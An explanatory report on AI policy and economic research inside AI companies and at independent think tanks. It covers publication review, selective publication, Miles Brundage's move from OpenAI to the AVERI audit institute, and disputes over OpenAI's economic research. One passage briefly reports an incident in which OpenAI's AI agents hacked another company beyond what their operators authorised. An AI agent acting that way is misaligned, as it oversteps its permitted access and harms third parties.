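# Policy and economic research inside AI companies and at independent think tanks

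## Who studies the effects of AI, and what independence means

Research on the effects of artificial intelligence is broadly either policy research or economic research. Policy researchers study how governments and companies should govern the technology, including which models need testing before release, who is liable for harm, and what a regulator may demand to see. Economic researchers study how AI affects jobs, pay and growth. The two fields overlap, since a good plan to support displaced workers depends on a good estimate of how many workers AI will displace.

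Much of this research now happens inside AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In-house research is research by a developer's employees on the company's own products or their effects. OpenAI has a chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and Anthropic has an internal think tank, the Anthropic Institute. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reported that Google and Anthropic had hired three prominent economics professors since May, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia. All three are on leave from their universities, and Chatterji is on leave from Duke.

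Universities, think tanks and governments do the rest of this research. An independent think tank is a policy research organisation that no AI developer owns or controls, though developers or their staff may fund it. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, one such think tank, published *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026), a guide to what US government surveys can show about AI at work. Government economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve Board in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* and judged the effects on the labour market so far to be small and somewhat mixed.

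The same person can hold roles at more than one of these institutions. Chad Jones, one of the professors who joined Anthropic, also joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI in July. Anthropic told Tiku that Jones serves on it as an independent expert.

### What outsiders cannot see

An economist with no company ties can count jobs and track wages from public statistics. Three other kinds of evidence sit with the developers.

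Usage data is a company's record of what people ask its AI systems to do, and each developer decides how much to share. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) gives figures on the tasks people bring to Anthropic's Claude models, sorted by O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. It breaks usage down by geography only for the consumer app, not for businesses that connect to Claude through software. Other developers share less. The average transparency score that Stanford researchers give developers fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with use after release among the most opaque areas, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*.

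Developers also have unreleased models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that leading companies use internal systems more capable than anything the public can buy, and that outsiders cannot afford to build their own for comparison, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. So an academic who measures how well AI does an accountant's work is testing an older product than the one the developer's staff use. A developer's forecasts of what its next models will do and who will pay for them also stay private unless the company publishes them.

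The companies know less than it may seem, though. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, told Tiku that usage data cannot show whether an outsourced worker is about to lose a job to an AI agent. A conversation with ChatGPT records the request and little about the employer's plans. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) makes the related point that information about what happens when people use AI at work is mostly with the organisations that deploy it, and that often nobody collects it.

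Researchers outside the AI companies can also survey workers directly. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports a national US survey that listed the ten most important tasks in each worker's occupation and asked which ones the worker performs and which ones AI helped with. The paper compares the answers with task figures drawn from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot conversations. No two of the four datasets had a correlation above 0.4. The paper also uses the survey to check exposure measures, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do and are not forecasts of job losses. Depending on the measure, exposure explained between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in actual use across occupations. Published estimates of what AI could do are therefore a weak substitute for records of what people do with it, and the companies' records, at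 least as now classified, differ from one another.

The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced in April, finds that policymakers lack timely and standardised information about how people use AI. Under the bill, developers could voluntarily send the Labor Department aggregated figures at least 91 days old, leaving out anything their contracts define as confidential, and no federal agency could hold a refusal against them. The department would publish the figures without naming the company that supplied them, so economists could not use the database to check any one developer's research. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised the bill in a release from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill from a second bipartisan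 group of senators would impose mandatory disclosure rules on certain AI companies, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission.

### Six questions about independence

Independence has at least six aspects, and a study can do well on some and badly on others. People tend to overlook this and call a researcher either independent or not.

1. Who chooses the topic? The OpenAI lobbyist Chris Lehane reportedly killed or sidelined research on several subjects, including long-run economic forecasting; Saunders, in *What OpenAI Stopped Studying*, recounts this from a New York Times article with anonymous sources.
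2. Who holds the data? Bick and colleagues had to leave Google's Gemini out of their comparison because Google's task-level figures are not public.
3. Who does the analysis? More than 15 percent of the ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data carry the label of editing documents, a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4 percent of workers.
4. Who approves publication? Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers which their new employers in the tech industry would not let them publish.
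5. Who words the public summary? In July 2026 Google released a report concluding that AI was helping workers and not replacing them, and major news outlets repeated that conclusion in their headlines.
6. Who pays the researcher now, or may hire them later? Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, said of his old floor at MIT that most people there could imagine a future job at Anthropic.

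The editing example shows why the third question should be asked separately, since results can be distorted even when nobody has acted in bad faith. The software that sorts conversations has the text but usually not the user's occupation, so it puts a lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist revising a paper in the same generic category. Bick and colleagues found that the ten most common tasks made up between 46 and 61 percent of use in the company datasets but 22 percent in their survey. Outsiders who download a finished table are also relying on the company's sorting. Other economists have used such tables to estimate which occupations AI affects most, and Bick and colleagues think those estimates are probably inaccurate.

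Most companies have some form of publication review, a process for approving, changing or blocking a paper before release. How strict it is may depend on which managers the research team reports to, since a chief scientist and a head of lobbying can have different concerns about the same draft. Carson's account is second-hand and names no company, and Carson chairs a political spending group backed by Anthropic and employees of leading AI firms, so it is weak evidence of how often companies block papers. But it is consistent with the account of Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher who gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving OpenAI in 2024.

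The last question is the hardest to answer from the outside. Authors can disclose grants, as Bick and colleagues do. Their funding came from the Walmart Foundation, a Harvard Business School institute on AI, and a joint grant from the Russell Sage Foundation and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. None of these is an AI developer, though Walmart is a very large employer with a stake in how automation goes. Grant disclosures do not cover jobs that authors hope to get. Casper worries that the prospect of such a job narrows what people study and recommend, and he has publicly sworn off working for a big tech company. His remark about colleagues is one person's impression, and the effect would be hard to measure because it would consist mainly of papers that nobody wrote.

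### One skewed study or a skewed set of studies

A study may be biased in its funder's favour because the researchers chose a flattering comparison or left out an awkward result. Even if every study is sound, the published set may still mislead because of selective publication, which means releasing some findings and withholding others according to what they show.

A company can bias the published evidence by choosing which studies to release, even if all the research is honest. Suppose AI has no effect on hiring in some occupation, and a company's economists run many careful studies, each with a normally distributed random error whose standard deviation is one percentage point. About half of the estimates will be above zero. If the company releases only those, the published average will be a gain of about 0.8 percentage points, because the upper half of a normal distribution centred on zero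 has a mean of √(2/π), or roughly 0.8, standard deviations. Re-running any of the published papers on its own data would give the same result, so it would not reveal the bias.

So the usual checks only work at the first level. Access to data and code lets critics find a bad comparison in a published paper, but it doesn't help them with unpublished ones. Pre-registration means publishing a study's question and method before seeing the results. It helps more with unpublished work, because outsiders can see when a registered study never appears, but it can't reveal a study that the company decided not to start.

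*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how technology companies can shape the available evidence by funding selectively, publishing selectively, or burying internal findings. Outsiders can still collect their own evidence, so limits on access matter too. Researchers who depend on a company's data feed may hesitate to publish work that could lead the company to cut them off, and some who gathered data directly from users have received legal threats. The examples come from social media companies, whose staff have over the past decade leaked research on harm to users or alleged that it was suppressed. AI developers have the same means, but whether they behave the same way is an open question.

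Medical researchers have measured a sponsorship effect, the tendency of findings to favour whoever paid for the study. Bias at either level can produce this effect.

### Who testifies to Congress

All this would matter less if lawmakers heard from plenty of other people. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), shows that industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 13 percent in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37 percent in the one that began in January 2025, while the academic share shrank to 15 percent. Saunders gives the 37 and 15 percent figures correctly but writes that industry's share tripled over the past decade. The period was about eight years, and the rise was slightly less than threefold.

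| Congress | Industry | Academia | Government | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | 13% | 26% | 35% | 26% |
| 116th (2019–20) | 19% | 35% | 17% | 30% |
| 117th (2021–22) | 28% | 19% | 25% | 28% |
| 118th (2023–24) | 27% | 25% | 15% | 33% |
| 119th (from 2025) | 37% | 15% | 10% | 38% |

The share of witnesses from academia has fluctuated, and government's share has fallen the most over the whole period. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group of witnesses, but that is true only when excluding the "other" category, which includes civil society and nonprofit organisations and is one percentage point larger.

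The early percentages also rest on very few people. Five witnesses appeared at AI hearings in 2017, against 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Academics made up 15 percent of the 2025 witnesses, or about 15 people, which is three times the total number of witnesses in 2017. Their number therefore rose even though their share fell. For the whole period, Stanford HAI counted 425 appearances at 107 hearings. Its staff found the hearings by searching titles and descriptions for words such as "algorithm" and "automation", then checked by hand that AI was the main subject. The stated cut-off date of 30 January 2025 cannot be right, because the count includes 102 witnesses from that year. It is presumably a mistake for 2026.

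Industry's share of witnesses appears to have risen, but it is only a rough guide to influence. The four categories do not separate AI developers from other companies. They also record one affiliation per witness, so a witness from a think tank that depends on a developer's donations would count as "other", and a professor with a consulting contract would count as academia. Most of the hearings were not about economics. General governance and national security together drew 187 witnesses, while finance and economic policy drew 39. Stanford HAI's *AI Index* itself has a steering committee with members from both academia and industry.

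Some hearings take place without the developers. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) covered a Senate subcommittee session in July. The experts it quoted came from a university think tank, a state business research centre, a local workforce group and an organisation that promotes skills-based hiring. They largely played down the risk of mass unemployment, and several wanted better data. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University asked Congress to link the government's business surveys to hiring and wage records. Economists could then compare firms that use AI with firms that do not, without needing anything from a developer.

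## Miles Brundage's departure from OpenAI and what followed

Miles Brundage did policy research at OpenAI for more than six years and left in October 2024 to continue that work outside the company. He joined in 2018 as a research scientist, became head of policy research, and was finally senior adviser for AGI readiness, advising OpenAI's executives and board. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Brundage used "readiness" to mean roughly the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely and for wide benefit.

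Brundage's teams started the programme in which outsiders attack OpenAI's models to find flaws, and they led work on the first several system cards, the documents in which the company describes a model's risks and tests. They also published research on regulating advanced AI and controlling access to computing hardware. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported his resignation as another loss from the company's safety staff, but the reasons Brundage gave had more to do with policy research.

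### His reasons for leaving

Brundage, in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, gave three reasons and found it hard to say which mattered most.

- **Publishing.** OpenAI had become so prominent, and people reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He also lacked the time for some of them.
- **Bias.** He had tried to be impartial about his employer and was sure he had not fully managed it. He also thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake.
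- **Work largely done.** He had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. The other half of the problem was preparing the rest of the world, and he expected to do that better from outside.

The essay is fairly weak evidence of censorship. Brundage thought it reasonable for companies to put some limits on publishing, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules. He named no paper that the company had blocked. He had already published on all six of the topics he listed for his future research, both before and during his time at OpenAI. He expected leaving to change his angle on them and how fast he could share findings. This suggests that the review process slowed and softened his work, but it doesn't do much to show whether any subject was off limits.

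He also praised OpenAI and said that, in many or most cases, people should work there. In his farewell message, which Obsolete's *End of an Era* reprints, he told colleagues that people nearly always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns.

There are reasons to discount the compliments a little. Brundage was still an employee when he published the essay, and its acknowledgements thank Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, for input on earlier drafts. Obsolete suspected larger frustrations, and noted that he left soon after reports that OpenAI wanted to restructure as a for-profit company. It also suggested that he might have been tactful because harsh public criticism could deter other safety-minded people from joining, which would be a loss if the company's culture could still change. This is speculation, and Obsolete concedes that Brundage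 may have had few complaints. But because Altman commented on drafts, the essay is probably not the bluntest version of Brundage's views. Brundage did still write bluntly that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, which he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute.

### Why policy research suffers more from being in-house

Brundage thought that policy research, more often than safety or security research, is better done outside a company. He made this point only briefly, but his other remarks in the essay suggest why he thought so.

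Policy research usually has to persuade people outside the company, often about a rule that would bind the company. If an OpenAI researcher argues for light regulation, readers will suspect self-interest. If the same researcher warns that AI is improving quickly and governments need to hurry, people often dismiss the warning as hype. Brundage gave avoiding this reaction as one of the main attractions of being independent. Readers therefore discount the research whatever it concludes, even when it is right. A security engineer who finds a way to steal a model has less of this problem, because colleagues can check the flaw and fix it, and the fix works whether or not the public trusts OpenAI.

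The distinction isn't sharp. A company also has a financial interest in claiming that its own model is safe, and Brundage has spent much of his time since leaving OpenAI on the question of who should check such claims. He allowed for this in 2024, when he wrote that independent safety research was also valuable and that OpenAI needed some people inside the company pushing for good policy positions.

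Brundage expected to lose access to information when he became independent. He accepted this because he thought there was plenty of public evidence and no large gap between the models inside the labs and those on sale. The second point no longer holds, given the unreleased models that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, so a researcher who leaves today gives up more than Brundage thought he was.

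### What happened to his teams

OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. The team's economic research group moved under the company's new chief economist, and the remaining staff went to other teams. Brundage arranged to hand some projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building OpenAI's Mission Alignment team.

Rosie Campbell, who had joined OpenAI in mid-2021 and worked closely with Brundage on policy research, left soon afterwards. Campbell had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and possible sentience in AI systems. In a farewell message, Campbell credited OpenAI with supporting policy research that others neglected, but said that after Brundage left and the team ended, there seemed to be no place left to do it. Campbell's message is better evidence than Brundage's essay that the reorganisation ended some work, because Campbell apparently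 wanted to continue it.

OpenAI closed the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, about 16 months after Brundage started handing projects to it. Achiam, who led the team, has since left the company. The projects may have continued after the team closed.

The next team with a similar brief is Strategic Futures, led since July 2026 by Dean Ball, a former senior policy adviser on AI at the White House. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) calls him a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and presents his hiring as part of OpenAI's preparations for a stock-market listing. *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (Axios, 2026) describes him as a vocal critic of both the AI industry and the government.

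Ball described the team's remit in *That Untravell'd World*, a post on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The team covers catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, effects on the labour market, and relations between AI companies, governments and society. It works on proposals for legislation and on how OpenAI governs itself. It reports to Kwon, the chief strategy officer who had commented on Brundage's essay. Brundage's last job was to advise both the board and the executives, while Ball mentions working with the executives, the lawyers and the policy staff, but not the board. The team may do honest research, but because it drafts legislation under a head of strategy, its work is also clearly useful for the company's lobbying, and readers should judge its proposals with that in mind.

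### What Ball says about his freedom to publish

Ball wrote that he would have turned the job down without a guarantee of independence. Nobody at OpenAI has approval or editorial control over his newsletter, his X account or the book he is due to publish in 2027, and he can publicly disagree with the company. But he said he may have to stay silent on lawsuits that involve OpenAI, and he can't discuss future products or other confidential plans. He also expected that he would choose to adjust his tone to suit the new role, as he had done at the White House. He expected no stark disagreements, because he shares many of the leadership's aims.

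This is a stronger promise than most in-house researchers get, but the post includes no similar assurance for his team's papers or for the people he hires, who have less bargaining power than a well-known former White House official. When the team launched its blog in August, Ball (2026) stated in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that posts there give their authors' views and not OpenAI's positions. This disclaimer does not make clear whether anyone at OpenAI reviews the drafts.

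Ball's public record so far is mixed. The first blog post is about the danger of concentrated power, and one of its principles is that no single company or oligopoly should control the economy. Ball stated this in general terms, but it is an awkward principle for a company of OpenAI's size. The post also cites the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents from OpenAI hacked another AI company. Ball concludes that agents can act in ways their operators did not authorise, but he doesn't mention that the operator was his employer. OpenAI published its own report on the incident six days later, so he was not concealing it, but an outside critic would probably have named the company.

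In September, Ball told Berruezo (2026) that "we should not think about AI as a race." He appeared to be disagreeing with his chief executive, since Obsolete had in 2024 counted Altman among those who want democracies to beat China to superhuman AI. None of this has harmed OpenAI much. The guarantee will face a real test if Ball supports a law that the company is lobbying against.

Ball joined for nearly the opposite reason that Brundage left. He had written for years about how AI companies should govern themselves and decided that his ideas would stay too abstract until he saw a company from the inside. He said this applied to his own career and that others could do good policy work from outside. Ball was also an adviser to the institute that Brundage founded.

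### AVERI and its money

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit think tank that Brundage co-founded in 2025 and launched publicly in January 2026. It wants independent experts to audit the companies that build the most advanced AI, much as accountants audit financial statements. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of operations. That comes to about $460,000 per person per year, including all other costs. This is a lot for a think tank, but Kahn notes that AI companies lure away many of the people qualified for this work with lucrative offers.

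OpenAI had offered to support whatever Brundage did next with money, early access to models and API credits, which give free use of a company's models through its developer interface. It promised not to review his publications in return. Brundage said in 2024 that he had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might damage his independence or the appearance of it. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI now refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts API credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Each company has a little leverage because it can stop providing credits, but AVERI could lose any one of the six and still have most of its access.

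The cash comes from elsewhere. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, listed these donors and added that none of them provides a majority of the funding:

- the organisations Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures and the AI Underwriting Company
- two individuals, Craig Falls and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator
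- several current and former employees of leading AI companies, none of them executives

The obvious gap in the rule is donations from employees. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability, which is plausible. An ordinary employee also can't offer AVERI a contract or withdraw its access to a model. But shares often make up most of what OpenAI's staff earn, according to Obsolete, so part of this money may depend on the success of the companies AVERI wants to see audited. Brundage published no amounts, so it is hard to say how much this matters.

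A different conflict of interest gets less attention. The AI Underwriting Company insures against AI risks and writes standards for AI systems, and Brundage said it gave AVERI money because it sees audits as a way to check compliance with those standards. It therefore stands to gain if audits become common. Two of its staff co-wrote AVERI's main paper with Bri Treece of Fathom, another donor, who also advises AVERI. None of this ties AVERI to an AI developer, but some of its backers would be disappointed by a finding that audits are not worth the cost.

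### What AVERI has published and what it could see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), AVERI's main publication, has 48 authors, including Ball. It observes that outsiders rarely learn how a company ran a safety test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. When a developer does let an outside assessor see private information, the developer can heavily influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessor publishes. The paper proposes giving auditors secure access to training processes, governance records, staff and the inner workings of models, and it sorts audits into four levels of assurance.

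The first level is the best current practice, in which the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. The paper recommends it as a starting point for all advanced developers. At the second level, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole. The paper calls for the leading companies to reach this level soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

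Brundage and colleagues also suggest how to keep auditors independent. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. People moving between audit and industry jobs would have to wait through a cooling-off period. Ball went from co-author and adviser to OpenAI manager in six months, the kind of move that cooling-off periods are meant to slow, though the proposal wouldn't obviously have applied to him because he advised a think tank and did not audit anyone.

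AVERI's staff have also helped write a first standard for outside evaluators and published a method for judging the quality of AI benchmarks. At the launch, Brundage told Kahn that AVERI did not intend to conduct audits itself, though his announcement allowed for pilot projects. The first public report from such a pilot, with Google DeepMind, came in August 2026.

The pilot addressed a conflict between testers and companies. A tester who sends questions to a company's model normally has to let the company see them, and the company could then train the model on them. The company could instead hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, but companies almost never do that. In the pilot, the weights and the questions were both encrypted and sent to an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved. According to OpenMined's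 *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers. AVERI used unreleased safety questions from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, and graded the results itself. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions.

This is technical progress, since a demonstration in 2024 had used only a small, outdated model and public test data, but it gave AVERI only modest access to the company. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the model as "frontier class", but it was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in a family that Google had released the year before. It probably didn't meet the definition in AVERI's own paper, which reserves "frontier" for systems no more than a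 year behind the best. AVERI also had to take some things on trust because, as MINT Research reports, it could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed the certificate showing that the enclave was running what it should. The test did not involve the training records, internal decisions or staff interviews that AVERI's paper asks for.

The results are not public either, as AVERI gave Google a confidential report and the partners published only the method. There may be good reasons for this in a first trial, and nothing suggests that Google suppressed a bad score. Still, Brundage left OpenAI partly because of limits on publishing, and AVERI's first findings on a company's model went only to that company. Brundage said that AVERI took no payment for the work. For audits on a larger scale, he has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule that companies may pay for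 an auditor but not choose one.

### What he has said from outside

In March 2025, Brundage publicly complained that a new OpenAI post misrepresented how the company had approached the 2019 release of GPT-2, a language model (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). This is the clearest example of something he could hardly have said as an employee. He had co-written a paper on GPT-2's policy implications in 2019, so he was disputing history he had been part of. Current employees may well raise such objections internally, but they seldom publicly accuse their employer of rewriting history.

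Someone inside OpenAI, however, could evidently have argued for audits as Brundage did. He had already proposed third-party auditing in a multi-author paper in 2020, while he worked there. AVERI later endorsed an Illinois bill requiring large AI developers to commission independent audits from 2028. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* records that OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it. The governor signed it in July 2026.

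Brundage seems to have gained control over his time and a better chance of being believed. He can work on a single proposal for years, recruit dozens of co-authors from rival institutions and tell reporters that AI companies "kind of write their own rules", without readers wondering how OpenAI benefits. Nobody can say how much of this OpenAI would have allowed, because there is no record of what its reviewers changed or what he decided not to submit.

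His new focus also leaves out economics, which was part of his old field. He had planned to study six topics after leaving, including AI's economic effects, such as how to tax AI and share its gains. The audits AVERI proposes would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI, but not what a company publishes about jobs and wages. The economic research group he used to oversee stayed at OpenAI.

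## The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

OpenAI was publishing research on AI and jobs well before it had a chief economist. The best-known example is *GPTs are GPTs*, which Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock released in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out. They estimated that about 19 percent of US workers held jobs in which language models could affect at least half of the tasks. The release of that estimate suggests that OpenAI was not determined to avoid talk of job losses.

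Two job advertisements suggest how the work changed. OpenAI's *Researcher, Economic Impacts*, which probably dates from before the 2024 reorganisation, describes AGI as a potential source of economic disruption and the Policy Research team as "research-first". It lists tools for predicting the effects of future systems among the company's aims. By August 2025, OpenAI was advertising for an Economic Research team whose purpose was "understanding and communicating" the economic implications of AI, and which would help shape the company's strategy and the wider public conversation. Job advertisements are weak evidence, but the new emphasis on communication is consistent with the changes to the team in between.

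Chris Lehane joined OpenAI in April 2024 and became its head of global affairs, a role that covers lobbying and government relations. He had worked in the Clinton White House and later for Airbnb, and Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* portrays him as a political fighter. Aaron “Ronnie” Chatterji became chief economist that October, just as Miles Brundage was leaving. Chatterji took over the economists from Brundage's team and, according to Gizmodo's account of a WIRED report, answered to Lehane.

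Chatterji was still chief economist in July 2026, but the report that he answers to Lehane dates from December 2025, and OpenAI may have changed the arrangement since. Dean Ball's Strategic Futures team, which also covers the labour market, reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has advertised for someone to run Econ Lab. In the advertisement, *Head of Econ Lab*, the foundation says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year in several fields, including jobs and economic impact. The lab would have a different manager from Chatterji's team, but it wouldn't be independent of OpenAI.

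A reporting line to the head of lobbying creates a conflict of interest, though it does not prove that anyone censored a paper. OpenAI also put TBPN, a technology talk show it bought in 2026, under Lehane while promising the show editorial independence (Fortune, 2026).

### What WIRED and The New York Times reported

The dispute became public in December 2025, when Maxwell Zeff reported in WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do. Four people told him this anonymously. They also said this was part of why at least two members of the economic research team had left.

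One of the two was Tom Cunningham, a former assistant professor who had also worked at Facebook and Twitter. He left in September 2025, frustrated by limits on publishing certain kinds of work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. WIRED learned of this message from sources but had a copy of Kwon's reply to the staff, so the public record of the reply is more reliable.

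Other outlets made the story sound worse as they retold it. Gizmodo reported that Cunningham wrote that the team was pretty much functioning as an advocacy arm, which is a stronger claim than that there was a tension. Futurism's *Closed Book* paraphrased "advocacy arm" as "propaganda arm". Both articles rely on WIRED's reporting, so they don't independently corroborate the story.

Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED. He now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. His profile there, *Tom Cunningham*, mentions without complaint his OpenAI research on how people use ChatGPT. That research, a large study of ChatGPT conversations, came out in the month he left, so OpenAI was willing to publish substantial work by him. His objection was presumably about other papers, which nobody has publicly named.

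Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers the AI industry from San Francisco, went further in a New York Times essay on 30 April 2026. Several people told her anonymously that Lehane had killed or sidelined research on five subjects:

- the environmental impact of AI
- the gap between men and women in using ChatGPT
- the gap between urban and rural areas in using it
- how ChatGPT steers people's decisions about their careers
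- long-run economic forecasting

Sun's sources also said OpenAI had a rule against releasing anything about a problem "until we have a solution for it". Saunders, who analysed Sun's essay, noted that this was its only claim from anonymous sources. Most of Sun's other sources, including Lehane, spoke on the record.

Sun's *notes on AI, labor, and China* mentions two and a half months of reporting and more than 50 interviews for the essay, though most of the interviews were about jobs rather than OpenAI's research programme. She also thinks in-house policy work is rarely credible, and said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that people who do policy advocacy inside an AI company are correctly seen as shills. This opinion doesn't make her reporting wrong, but it is relevant when judging it.

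The two reports support each other to some extent, since they came from different journalists at different publications and both describe a reluctance to release bad news. But OpenAI's economic research team is small, and some of Sun's sources may be the same people who talked to WIRED. Together, the reports are therefore weaker evidence than two reports with separate sources would be.

### OpenAI's reply

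Kwon answered Cunningham's criticism in a Slack message to employees. He wrote that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it should work on solutions as well as point out problems. He argued that OpenAI is more than a research institution because it also puts AI into the world, and so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes", as Windows Central quotes him. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company had expanded the scope of its economic research since it hired Chatterji.

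Kwon's argument has some merit. A university economist who finds that AI is hurting junior workers can publish the result and move on. When OpenAI publishes the same finding, people will reasonably ask what it plans to do, since it sells the product and could change it. A company that kept announcing harms and did nothing about them would deserve criticism too.

Lehane told Sun that "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." According to Saunders, Lehane did not deny that some internal research had lost priority, and he presented this as a preference about method. That preference would explain dropping long-run forecasting, which is speculative for a technology this new, but it is a poor explanation for dropping the other research. Measuring how much electricity a data centre uses, or how many rural users ChatGPT has, is highly applied work.

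Lehane has also been open about wanting industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric about AI, as Angelo (2026) reported in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*. This was a week after someone firebombed Sam Altman's home, and Lehane had good reason to worry about how frightened people were becoming. Still, an executive who is trying to calm the public has a conflict of interest when he also has a say in whether alarming research goes ahead.

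The economists gave their own account in OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*, a post about how they choose topics. They list three areas:

- the labour market, including layoffs, new kinds of work and entrepreneurship
- how organisations adopt AI and where that creates or blocks value
- changes in the technology that could transform the economy, such as AI that improves itself, and how economic power is distributed

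OpenAI's economic researchers describe themselves as a small team that can't answer every question. They say they want to measure and inform without overclaiming, and to show where AI may cause disruption as well as where it creates opportunity. OpenAI has since brought in outsiders. It lists a Wharton professor as economist in residence and several doctoral students as visiting researchers, and it supports projects by other academics.

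The post is a reasonable defence against the charge that the team ignores job losses, because its list includes layoffs. But none of Sun's five subjects appears on the list by name, and the post mentions economic forecasting only as something that has always been difficult. It also doesn't explain who approves a finished paper or what happens when a result is embarrassing, which were the points in dispute.

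### Publishing a problem only with its solution

Kwon's position allows OpenAI to publish findings about a problem before working on it, whereas the rule that Sun's sources described would keep the problem private until the work was done. OpenAI has not publicly adopted the rule, and Sun's sources may have been quoting one manager's remark. The effects of such a rule are still worth examining because it sounds responsible.

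OpenAI's reported rule resembles a practice that works well in computer security, but the reasons for that practice don't carry over to economic research. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the maker first and waits, often for 90 days, before telling the public. The delay makes sense because publishing early would help attackers and the maker is the one who can fix the flaw, while the deadline stops the maker from stalling. The reported rule has no deadline, and publishing economic research early helps no attacker. The people who could act on a finding about rural users or junior workers are mostly outside OpenAI, in governments, schools, unions and other companies, and they need the finding in order to start.

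The rule would bias the published record even if OpenAI applied it honestly, because favorable findings need no solution and could all be published. Suppose the team finishes ten sound studies, five of which find a harm, and the company has a remedy for one of the five. It would then publish the five studies that found no harm and the one with a remedy, so one in six published studies would show a harm, compared with half of all those completed. The bias would be worst for the most serious problems, because those tend to be the hardest to solve.

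How much the public would lose depends on whether someone else can do the study. For the five subjects, the position is roughly this:

| Subject | What outsiders can do | What OpenAI's records would add |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact | Use utility filings and planning documents | Energy and water per request and for training |
| Gender gap in use | Survey people | Use by the same people over time |
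| Urban–rural gap in use | Survey people, with few answers from small places | Patterns across a very large number of users |
| Career advice | Put test questions to ChatGPT | What real users ask and how they respond |
| Long-run forecasting | Forecast from public models and statistics | Tests of unreleased models, product plans and expected sales |

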